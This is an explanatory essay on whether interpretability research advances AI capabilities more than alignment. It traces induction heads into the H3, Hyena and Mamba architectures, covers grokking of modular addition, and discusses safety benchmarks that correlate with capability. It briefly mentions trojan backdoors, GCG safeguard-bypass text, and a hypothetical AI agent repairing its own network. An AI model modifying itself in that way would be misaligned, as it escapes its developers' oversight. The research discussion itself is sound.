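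| Hobbhahn and Chan | Low risk as a way of detecting something inside a model, but higher risk if it lets engineers improve models faster. |

Suppose the researcher now adds a function that repairs the faulty component. Users gain control over the model, which counts in the tool's favour under Kross's steering rule. Engineers also gain a quick way to improve their models, which counts against the tool under his rule about training and under Hobbhahn and Chan's concern about faster iteration. The toy-model question gives little guidance because the tool works on any transformer.

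The tool would probably help engineers sooner than safety researchers, even if its author built it for safety, because the user has to start with an answer they already know is wrong. Engineers have plenty of these, since they can check arithmetic and computer code automatically. Safety researchers who worry about deception have far fewer, since the main difficulty with a deceptive answer is noticing it. A version that found suspicious computations without a known error would be more useful to them.

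### Measuring safety and capability separately

All of these rules assume that an author can predict whether a result will help alignment or capabilities more. That is doubtful if results that are more useful for one also tend to be more useful for the other, as Hobbhahn and Chan expected. Nanda also expected this correlation if interpretability succeeded, though he still thought the field far better on balance than most capabilities work.

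The same disagreement came up after Soares (2023), in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, asked people to stop pushing the frontier directly and for its own sake. Soares suggested that they try to find out how modern AI systems work instead. A commenter objected that the two kinds of research can't be cleanly separated, because a successful interpretability tool is a debugging tool, and programmers in fields such as computer graphics make much faster progress when they can see what their programs are doing.

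Soares has since explained why he expects capability gains to come first. He thinks a trained network is full of messy shortcuts that make it inefficient and prone to error, and that anyone who untangles them in order to direct the network will also see how to make it work better. If he is right about the order, publishing could do harm even when the eventual benefit to safety is larger, because the capability gains might arrive before the safety gains.

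Another commenter under *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* thought transparency research had helped safety with almost no effect on capabilities, and asked for one major advance that it had decisively influenced. A third participant named Hyena, a network architecture whose designers cited interpretability findings, but a citation does not show that the findings were decisive.

The commenter who had asked for an example agreed that safety and capability are hard to separate by argument, but proposed measuring both. A researcher would test a model before and after applying a method, scoring it on general ability, such as accuracy on a wide range of tasks, and on a safety goal, such as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model. If only the safety scores improve, the method has helped safety without making the model more capable.

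Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated a related question. They asked whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable models. They first arranged the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests in a table, B, with one row for each model and one column for each test, and put all the columns on the same scale. They then found the direction along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component or PC1, and used it to give each model *i* a single score:

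capability score of model *i* = (B · PC1)*ᵢ*

This one score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

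About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A test's purpose was a poor guide to whether it was one of them, because some tests with similar purposes had different results. On every test, a higher score means a safer model.

| Purpose | Test with a high correlation | Correlation | Test with a low or negative correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | ETHICS: recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 | MACHIAVELLI: avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.499 |
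| Bias | BBQ: questions with enough context to answer | 0.768 | BBQ: ambiguous questions | −0.373 |
| Resistance to attack | ANLI: language questions chosen to fool earlier models | 0.815 | GCG: computer-generated text that tries to bypass safeguards | −0.284 |
| Calibration (correlation with accuracy) | Brier score | 0.955 | Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.201 |

The calibration results have a mathematical explanation. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score measures the average squared error of its probabilities, and Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

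Brier score = calibration error + refinement

If a model is right with probability *p* at a given level of confidence, its refinement term there is *p*(1 − *p*). A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time has a refinement term of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For a model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, the term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the second gets a much lower, and therefore better, Brier score only because it is more accurate. Reporting this as a safety improvement would mislabel a capability improvement. The Brier score may still be suitable for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

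These findings give some support to both sides of the forum dispute. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were poor predictors of the correlations, so researchers have reason to distrust their own intuition about who benefits from a result. But many of the tests measured something separate from capability, so scores on them don't always rise with it.

The study left out transparency research, which had no well-established benchmarks, and that is a large gap for judging interpretability results. It also compared finished models with one another, while the commenter had proposed measuring what a method does to one model. The two approaches can give different answers. More capable models tend to do better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a correlation of 0.812, but somebody could still find a method that makes one model more truthful without changing its other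 abilities.

Later studies show that the choice of test and metric can strongly affect such correlations. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that barely distinguished models or had formatting problems. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same concept. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models tended to do worse. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, were exceptions to the general pattern.

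Desai and colleagues also found that, across reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. A safety test and a capability test may therefore produce similar rankings partly because both use multiple-choice questions. An author who wants to measure safety separately from capability should use several formats for each.

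Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that metrics from a single safety test can correlate very differently with MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. In the safety test, R-Judge, a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides which are unsafe. Using the same answers from 20 models, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Specificity, the share of safe records correctly judged safe, correlated at only 0.16. The correlation for specificity had been 0.85 in the first nine models, so an author who tests a method on a handful of models could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

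The same study provides some evidence that developers can improve safety separately from capability. In a larger group of about 40 models, those with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to another. Wang and colleagues caution that this does not establish a cause, partly because their knowledge tests may miss the abilities that matter for agents.

### What a result makes possible

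Even a careful before-and-after test measures only what a method does now, so it cannot show whether the result will inspire a new design or save engineers from useless experiments. A single ratio of safety to capability has the same limitation. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* argues that the usual debate reduces a lot of complexity to one-dimensional quantities.

*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* instead compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where researchers unlock each technology faster if they already have the ones that lead to it. Some paths lead to safe superintelligent AI and others to dangerous superintelligent AI, and the player wins if researchers reach a safe version first. A technology is good if receiving it for free would improve the player's chances, given what everyone else is likely to do. The value of a result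 therefore depends on the surrounding research and can change over time. As a shorthand, a commenter preferred to keep a cruder model in which each result adds different amounts to an alignment tank and a capabilities tank, and the alignment tank has to fill first.

The post applies its picture to robustness, a model's ability to cope with unusual inputs. An alignment researcher might want robustness as one part of a larger safety plan, while other people use it to make AI work in new settings and ignore the rest of the plan. One more paper could also matter more than the researcher might expect. The post counts only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at a major machine learning conference in 2022, so one good paper is roughly a fiftieth of that work. Most of those papers deal with present-day applications, not with the kind of robustness that superintelligent AI would need. Allowing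 for this, the post's guess is that there are effectively about ten competitors.

According to the post, research that opens up entirely new capabilities is more concerning than research that makes existing products 5 per cent better. The invented error-locating tool would therefore be more worrying if an AI agent could use it to find and repair faults in its own network than if engineers could use it to correct many arithmetic mistakes. An agent that could do this would bring closer the self-improvement that Shovelain and Mckernon fear, and testing the tool on a model too weak to use it this way would not reveal the danger.

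## Induction heads and the H3 and Hyena architectures

Hobbhahn and Chan counted two papers as motivated by interpretability. Both cited the same finding about how a model uses earlier text to predict what comes next.

### How an induction head works

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model usually predicts later tokens in a text more accurately than earlier ones, because it has more preceding text to use. Researchers call this in-context learning. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that most in-context learning comes from pairs of attention heads that complete repeated patterns.

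Take the text "Ada Lovelace met Ada", with one token for each word. A head in an early layer marks each position with the token before it:

| Position | Token | Mark left by the early head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | none |
| 2 | Lovelace | follows "Ada" |
| 3 | met | follows "Lovelace" |
| 4 | Ada | follows "met" |

The model now has to predict the fifth token. A head in a later layer, the induction head, compares the current token, "Ada", with the marks and finds a match at position 2. It copies the token there, which makes the model more likely to write "Lovelace" next. The general rule is:

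[A][B] … [A] → [B]

The rule works for any A and B, so it can handle a name that never appeared in training. An ordinary transformer needs at least two attention layers to implement it, because the induction head relies on information written by a head in an earlier layer.

Large models are too complicated for researchers to read this mechanism from the parameters, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head qualified if it attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier copy and raised that token's score. Because the tokens were random, memorised phrases could not explain the result.

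"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing a model's average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. This difference then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there, which means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49). Induction heads formed during the same stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. One-layer models showed no abrupt rise and formed no induction heads.

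Two experiments tested whether the heads were the cause. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The other experiment changed the architecture. An attention head normally compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position. Olsson and colleagues blended each key with the one before it:

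new key(*j*) = *s* × key(*j*) + (1 − *s*) × key(*j* − 1)

Training sets *s* to a value between 0 and 1. The key for "Lovelace" then contains part of the key for "Ada", so a single head can find the match. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they otherwise did.

The evidence was weaker for large models, where the team had correlations but no removal experiments. Later work has supplied some of the missing experiments. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on an artificial prediction task. It severely weakened a 3-billion-parameter model, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The mechanism has also proved simple enough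 to analyze mathematically. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length. Neither study settles whether induction heads explain most in-context learning in a frontier model.

### What H3 took from the finding

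Attention is expensive for long texts because each token has to be compared with every earlier one. The number of comparisons for n tokens grows with n². State space models (SSMs) avoid this cost. They read tokens in order and keep a summary of fixed size, called the state:

*x*(*i*) = A *x*(*i* − 1) + B *u*(*i*)

*y*(*i*) = C *x*(*i*) + D *u*(*i*)

Here *u*(*i*) is the input at position *i*, *x*(*i*) is the state, *y*(*i*) is the output, and training determines the matrices A to D. Since the same matrices apply at every position, the effect of one token on a later one depends only on the distance between them. This makes the calculation a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform can perform in about n log n steps. Increasing the length of a text from 2,048 to 65,536 tokens multiplies n² by 1,024, but n log n by only about 47.

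In 2022 SSMs were still clearly worse than transformers at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tasks to find out why. In the induction head task, a model has to recall which token came after a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then, given "a" again, has to answer "2". Fu and colleagues chose the tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve variants of them accounts for most in-context learning. They tested two-layer models, including two existing SSM designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces:

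| Model | Accuracy on the induction head task (per cent) | Accuracy on associative recall (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that existing SSMs lacked two abilities: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens at different places in the text. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. It computes three signals from each token, Q, K and V, as attention does, and combines them as follows, where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries:

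output = Q ⊙ SSM_diagonal(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

The shift SSM delays its input by one or more steps, and the diagonal SSM can carry a value forward through the rest of the text. The table below traces "Ada Lovelace met Ada" through one part of an H3 layer that responds only to the word "Ada".

| Step | Ada | Lovelace | met | Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: is this token "Ada"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K after the shift: was the previous token "Ada"? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
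| Shifted K × V: what to store | – | Lovelace | – | – |
| Diagonal SSM: what the memory holds | – | Lovelace | Lovelace | Lovelace |
| Q: is this token "Ada"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | – | – | – | Lovelace |

The shift serves the same function as the early attention head, and the two multiplications do the matching. Fu and colleagues' worked proof that H3 can solve associative recall uses a separate head for each of four possible keys. This is easy with four keys but hard with the thousands of names and phrases in real text.

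They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured their perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A transformer scored 20.6.

| SSM design | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
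| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3 beat the older design by 3.0 points when neither had attention, but by only 0.2 when both had two attention layers. Adding a little attention to the older design therefore gave most of the gain H3 had made by solving the two tasks. Fu and colleagues acknowledged that others had already combined SSMs with attention in this way.

Larger hybrids of H3 and attention also did well. One with 2.7 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public text collection, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. The speed came from the recurrent form of SSMs and did not depend on induction heads. Neither did the new algorithm the team wrote to make training efficient on modern chips.

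### Hyena

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) generalised H3. Hyena alternates between a convolution as long as the text and multiplication by a signal computed from the input. H3 is the case with two rounds, and Hyena allows any number. A small neural network generates the convolution's weights, so a longer text does not require more parameters. The amount of computation again grows as n log n.

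The Hyena paper used interpretability in two ways. It cited Olsson and colleagues and the H3 paper as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do, which suggested that a substitute needing less computation might be possible. It also extended the recall and induction tests to longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and used the results to choose between designs. On associative recall with sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2 per cent, while the other attention-free designs scored almost nothing. Models ranked in the same order on the small tests as on the Pile.

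At 355 million parameters, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile, against 9.1 for a GPT-style transformer, with 18 per cent less training computation. Poli and colleagues rounded this to equal quality with 20 per cent less computation. A Hyena layer was twice as fast as highly optimised attention at about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. At 2,000 tokens, a common training length at the time, it was slower than optimised attention despite doing fewer calculations, because it used the chips less efficiently.

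### Whether this was a capability advance

In September 2023 Magdalena Wache presented H3 on LessWrong as the first real example of a harm that had until then been mostly theoretical. As evidence, Wache cited the H3 paper's account of its inspiration and the change in computation from n² to n log n.

Chan replied that authors had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that as far as he knew it had produced no real ones, and especially none that had persisted with scaling. He cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computation tend to beat those that build in human insight. There were a few exceptions, such as attention and better ways of encoding word order. Chan thought that H3 should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction, but he did not conclude that everything was safe to publish, since a single success could have a very large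 effect.

Another commenter counted far more papers using interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment, and said that all the capabilities papers relied on Anthropic's work on transformers. The commenter blamed the exploratory style of that work, arguing that studying transformers in general produces many kinds of insight, most of which capabilities researchers are better placed to use. The commenter thought that studying a model's values would produce fewer insights overall but more that help alignment. Someone replied that ambitious interpretability aims at a general understanding of models, so it is unfair to judge it by how many alignment techniques it has produced so far.

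The argument resumed in 2024, in a forum discussion of whether commercial incentives explained the popularity of interpretability. One participant said that no one had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. They gave little weight to papers that introduce a new technique, because they thought authors were poor judges of whether their own techniques work. They also expected most substitutes for attention that need less compute to be bad until somebody proved otherwise.

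The main reply was that the influence could be real even if no one could trace it. The reply held that Olah's work had shaped how many people think about neural networks, much as a good linear algebra textbook improves research without being credited for particular results. The sceptic answered that the most useful intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere, and asked for an example of interpretability work that had changed how capabilities researchers think. A third participant suggested that interpretability projects also contribute to capabilities by training people in ordinary machine learning engineering, since some of them later take jobs improving models.

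### What became of H3 and Hyena

By the time of the 2024 discussion, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) had found that H3 and Hyena performed worse than a transformer trained on the same data. This transformer was stronger than the one in the Hyena paper. At about 360 million parameters, its perplexity was 9.44, against 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3.

Arora and colleagues traced 82 per cent of the average gap to associative recall, the ability that H3 was supposed to have gained. They looked at tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same text but rare in training. These tokens made up only 6.4 per cent of the total. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on them, better than the 3.43 of a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

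The small tests had been too easy. Each sequence contained only one question, always at the end, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Ordinary text requires a model to recall many things at different distances. H3 and Hyena apply the same convolution weights to every text, so they can't adjust to the distance between a name and its last appearance. Arora and colleagues proved that for a harder version of the test, with many questions per sequence, the width such a model needs grows with the length of the text. Attention does not have this problem. Replacing less than 10 per cent of the layers with ones that adapt to the input was enough to outperform the transformer.

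Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, reached a related diagnosis in the same month. Dao had been one of the two lead authors of H3. Mamba simplifies the H3 block by merging it with an MLP, and changes the SSM so that its parameters depend on the current token. In the simplest case, the state follows this rule:

*h*(*t*) = (1 − *g*(*t*)) *h*(*t* − 1) + *g*(*t*) *x*(*t*)

The model computes *g*(*t*) from the token *x*(*t*). If *g* is close to 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its memory. If *g* is close to 1, it clears the memory and stores the token. Gu and Dao call this selection, and they based their intuition for it on two artificial tasks, including the induction head task. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved that task perfectly on sequences of a million, while no other design in the comparison could handle more than twice its training length.

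Their tests also show that little of this came from H3's own mechanism. In selective copying, the other task, a model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore the noise between them. H3 scored 57.0 per cent. A model with selection but without H3's multiplications scored 97.0, and the complete Mamba design scored 99.8. Gu and Dao wrote that earlier papers had been wrong to expect the multiplications alone to solve such tasks, because multiplications do not move information along the sequence. On a set of standard language tests, Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3 per cent, the H3 hybrid of similar size averaged 58.0, and Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion parameters, averaged 61.7.

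The tests became a tool for designing models. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) assembled six small tasks, including three forms of recall, each of which takes minutes to train. They called the method mechanistic architecture design. They then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that designs that did well on the small tasks tended to have lower perplexity at scale. The correlation was strongest among designs of the same type. The best new hybrids had up to 20 per cent lower perplexity than existing designs for the same amount of computation. Hobbhahn and Chan called this route faster iteration.

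Companies have since released hybrid models. Nvidia's Nemotron hybrids combine some attention layers with Mamba-2 layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, combine attention with a form of linear attention, which approximates standard attention with less compute. The linear attention in both models uses the delta rule, which corrects what the memory already holds for a key before storing something new. *Complex KDA* (2026) extends Kimi Linear's version.

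The parts of these designs have different origins:

| Component | Origin | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head task | Olsson and colleagues | H3, Hyena, Mamba |
| Associative recall task | Memory models from 1969 onwards; tests of neural networks from 2014 and 2016 | H3, Hyena, *Zoology*, mechanistic architecture design |
| State space layer | Control theory, adapted to neural networks before H3 | H3, Mamba, Nemotron |
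| Multiplying signals computed from the input | Linear attention and older recurrent networks | H3, Hyena |
| Short convolution before the main layer | A standard operation, which H3 presented as a shift SSM | Mamba, Mamba-2 |
| Parameters that depend on the input | Gates in older recurrent networks, generalised by Gu and Dao | Mamba, Nemotron |
| Mixing attention with cheaper layers | Hybrids that came before H3's | H3, Nemotron, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear |

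The short convolution is the component most like an induction head. It gives each position access to the positions just before it, as the early attention head does. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the counterpart in Mamba-2 as a local memory that the model uses before updating its state. Smeared keys are also a short convolution, two tokens long. But the resemblance doesn't show that the H3 layer was derived from induction heads, because Fu and colleagues said linear attention loosely inspired it. RWKV, a recurrent language model from 2021, gets a similar effect from token shift, which mixes each position with the previous one.

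Nemotron therefore descends from H3 through Mamba, while Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear are less directly related, since their main layers come from the linear attention that H3 also borrowed from. Chan's reply still holds for H3 and Hyena, which did not become standard designs, but no longer for the whole line of work, because Mamba's layers have lasted and the induction head task helped to motivate them. The sceptic's narrower claim from 2024, that interpretability has made no major counterfactual contribution, is harder to refute, because researchers already had SSMs, hybrids and the associative recall task, and could have found the same weakness without knowing about induction heads.

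This line of work also provides the example the sceptic asked for. *Zoology*, Mamba and mechanistic architecture design all cite Olsson and colleagues in explaining why they test recall. However, each of these papers, like Hyena, shares at least one author with H3. The documentable influence passed largely through one small network of researchers, so it is little evidence of how engineers at the leading companies think.

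### The four questions in March 2022

Olsson and colleagues could reasonably have judged that the leading capabilities teams did not need their result, because those teams were scaling up transformers, which form induction heads during training anyway. A smaller group working on alternatives to attention that use less compute did need it. Their models trailed transformers by several points of perplexity, and the researchers did not know which ability the models lacked.

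The findings this group used would probably have been discovered independently. An earlier Anthropic paper had described induction heads in small models, and recall tests were decades old. The later paper added evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning in models of many sizes. That evidence came from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 removals of single heads. Few outside groups could have repeated this work quickly, but testing an SSM on associative recall didn't require all of that evidence.

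The answer to the question about toy and frontier models was mixed, because Olsson and colleagues had established the mechanism in small networks and found signs of it in much larger ones. The finding was also general, since every transformer with two or more layers seemed to learn the mechanism. Under Hobbhahn and Chan's later advice, it would have counted as a foundational insight and gone to trusted readers first.

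The paper gave several safety reasons for the research. In-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after a long text, and the sudden change during training offered a way to study how abilities, including dangerous ones, can appear abruptly. These reasons supported further study but gave safety researchers nothing they could immediately apply to a model, while engineers got a short test for new designs. Nanda, one of the paper's lead authors, would still have published under the rule he stated in 2023, because the result clearly added to the understanding of models.

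The answer about need was right for the largest teams but would have been misleading on its own. A few specialists turned the finding into an architecture in less than ten months, which fits Byrnes's picture of a pioneer searching the literature better than Wentworth's "nobody cares" model.

The answer about independent discovery has held up best. The basic mechanism and the recall tests were already public, so keeping the March 2022 paper private would probably have delayed H3 by months at most and might not have prevented Mamba. This estimate is uncertain because Fu and colleagues chose their tests because of the new evidence, and without it they might have looked for the weakness elsewhere.

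The generality of the finding was a better warning than model size that it would influence model design. Studying a two-layer network was enough to suggest a test that researchers later used to choose designs with billions of parameters. An author who asked only whether the result came from a toy model would have underestimated that influence.

Publishing was probably still the right decision. The known downside is that it helped somewhat to make processing long texts more efficient, but other research was already making most of that progress possible. Interpretability also gained one of its most studied mechanisms. Differential publishing would have been difficult. The paper could have left out the smeared keys, but engineers benefited most from its central claim, that a simple copying task reveals how well a language model learns from its context.

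## How a small network learned modular addition

Hobbhahn chose Nanda's study of a tiny network that can only do modular addition as an example of interpretability research that might one day increase capabilities. The network looks much less useful than induction heads, which understandably interested engineers because they seem to form in every transformer with two or more layers.

The example appears in Hobbhahn's essay *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*. The title borrows an idea from biosecurity: research on walls mostly helps defenders, while research on making viruses more capable mostly helps attackers. Hobbhahn thought that many forms of interpretability favour the defender because they help alignment more than capabilities, but that a thorough understanding of one specific phenomenon might have almost no such advantage. Nanda had studied one such phenomenon, grokking,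 in which a network suddenly learns to generalise long after memorising its training data. Hobbhahn saw some chance that the analysis would improve capabilities in the long run, but still thought Nanda had been right to publish it.

Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability worried him least, because it dealt with toy models and scientific puzzles far from the frontier. If it did lead to more capable AI, he expected a "pretty indirect and diffuse trajectory". The work might contribute to a general science of deep learning that later led to better models, or it might draw people into interpretability, some of whom would advance capabilities. He thought the benefits for alignment were minor to moderate, but that they strongly outweighed this risk.

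Hobbhahn agreed about the balance but described a more specific route to faster learning. Nanda's insight might help explain how networks generalise quickly, and other researchers might then change how they train networks.

### From memorising to generalising

Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking, in which a network starts to do well on unseen examples long after it has learned its training data, in 2022. To find out what happens inside a network when it groks, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Numbers wrap round at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the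 unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

The team worked out the algorithm that the network had learned. The network places each number on a circle, as if on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a number *a*, a modulus *p* and a frequency *k*, the angle is 2π*ka*/*p*. The network represents this angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers with a school formula, writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*:

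cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A matching formula gives the sine. Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score, which is approximately a weighted sum over a few frequencies:

score(*c*) = Σ α(*k*) cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*, which makes *c* the correct answer. Take *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. The sum is 8, so the correct answer is 1. With *k* = 1 and a weight of 1, the answer 1 scores cos(2π) = 1, while its neighbours 0 and 2 each score cos(2π/7) ≈ 0.62. Adding more frequencies widens the gap:

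| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1 and 2 | *k* = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

With *p* = 113, a single wave does not clearly separate the correct answer, which scores 1, from all the others. At frequency *k* = 1, the neighbours of the correct answer score 0.998. At *k* = 52, they score −0.97, but an answer that is 50 too high scores 0.998. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer 50 too high would score only about 0.1.

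These five waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of them clearly harmed performance. Keeping only the five reduced the network's loss by 70 per cent, so the other components had only been adding noise.

Knowing the algorithm let the team follow its development during training. They tested how well the network did using only the five waves, and how well it did on the training data without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400 it gradually built the wave algorithm, although its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Over the next few thousand passes it discarded what it had memorised, and accuracy jumped. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, drove the shift from memorising to the wave algorithm, because the algorithm needs smaller parameters.

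### What the authors could have known in January 2023

Capabilities teams had no obvious use for these results. Companies do not need transformers for addition modulo 113, and slow generalisation probably did not limit large language models. Nanda and colleagues found that the delay disappeared with enough data, and language models train on enormous amounts of text. They also confirmed that stronger weight decay makes grokking happen sooner, but earlier research had already shown this in toy models.

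Keeping the full algorithm private would probably not have kept it unknown for long. Part of it was already known, because Ziming Liu and colleagues had found in 2022 that small transformers generalise on modular addition when they arrange numbers in a circle. Andrey Gromov's *Grokking Modular Arithmetic*, which studied the same task, appeared in the same month as the paper by Nanda and colleagues.

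The network was a toy model. Nanda and colleagues warned that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures applied only to small networks on one task. Neither engineers nor safety researchers could use the result immediately, but it added to the understanding of models, so Nanda's own rule favoured publishing it.

### The same waves in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that GPT-2-XL puts numbers on a circle, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap round and a circle is not obviously useful for it. Fourier features are representations built from waves. After the team trained the model further on sums written in English, such as 15 + 93, some of its components favoured all answers close to 108, while others favoured even numbers or numbers ending in 8.

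The model used slow waves to estimate the size of the answer and fast waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, to get the last digit right. Removing the slow waves from the MLP layers reduced accuracy from 99.7 to 35.9 per cent, and the model then tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers reduced accuracy to 78.4 per cent and caused errors smaller than 6.

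The waves came from the model's original training on text. When the team trained the smaller GPT-2 on sums from scratch, it reached only 54 per cent accuracy. It reached 100 per cent when they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters a network.

The team found similar waves in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They could not look inside GPT-4, but all of its errors on their sums were multiples of 10, as expected from a model that gets the last digit right. This is weak evidence, because forgetting to carry in column addition produces the same kind of error.

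Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested the idea on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To check that GPT-J uses this shape, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with those the helix predicted for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the right number's real activations. They concluded that all three models add by rotation. Other researchers think that language models rely on a collection of rules of thumb. The helix also described some other tasks less well, including integer division.

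Similar waves exist in much larger models. *Convergent Evolution* (Deqing Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in Llama 4, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. It also found them in word embeddings older than the transformer, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. A wave therefore doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it. In one comparison, an older type of recurrent network had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer trained on the same text, but a simple probe could not read the last digit from the recurrent network's embeddings. The probe scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

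*Convergent Evolution* lists the grokking paper among studies that inferred too much from such waves. The criticism is only partly fair, because Nanda and colleagues also removed the waves and measured how much worse the network performed. But the criticism weakens the apparent link between the toy network and language models. The toy network developed its waves because its task wraps around at 113, whereas language models seem to get theirs partly from people's habit of writing numbers in base ten.

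### Number embeddings

If models learn to represent numbers as waves, engineers can supply the waves from the start. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, replaced the several tokens of a long number with a single one, using a pair of values for each digit:

(cos(2π*x*/*T*), sin(2π*x*/*T*)), with *T* = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on

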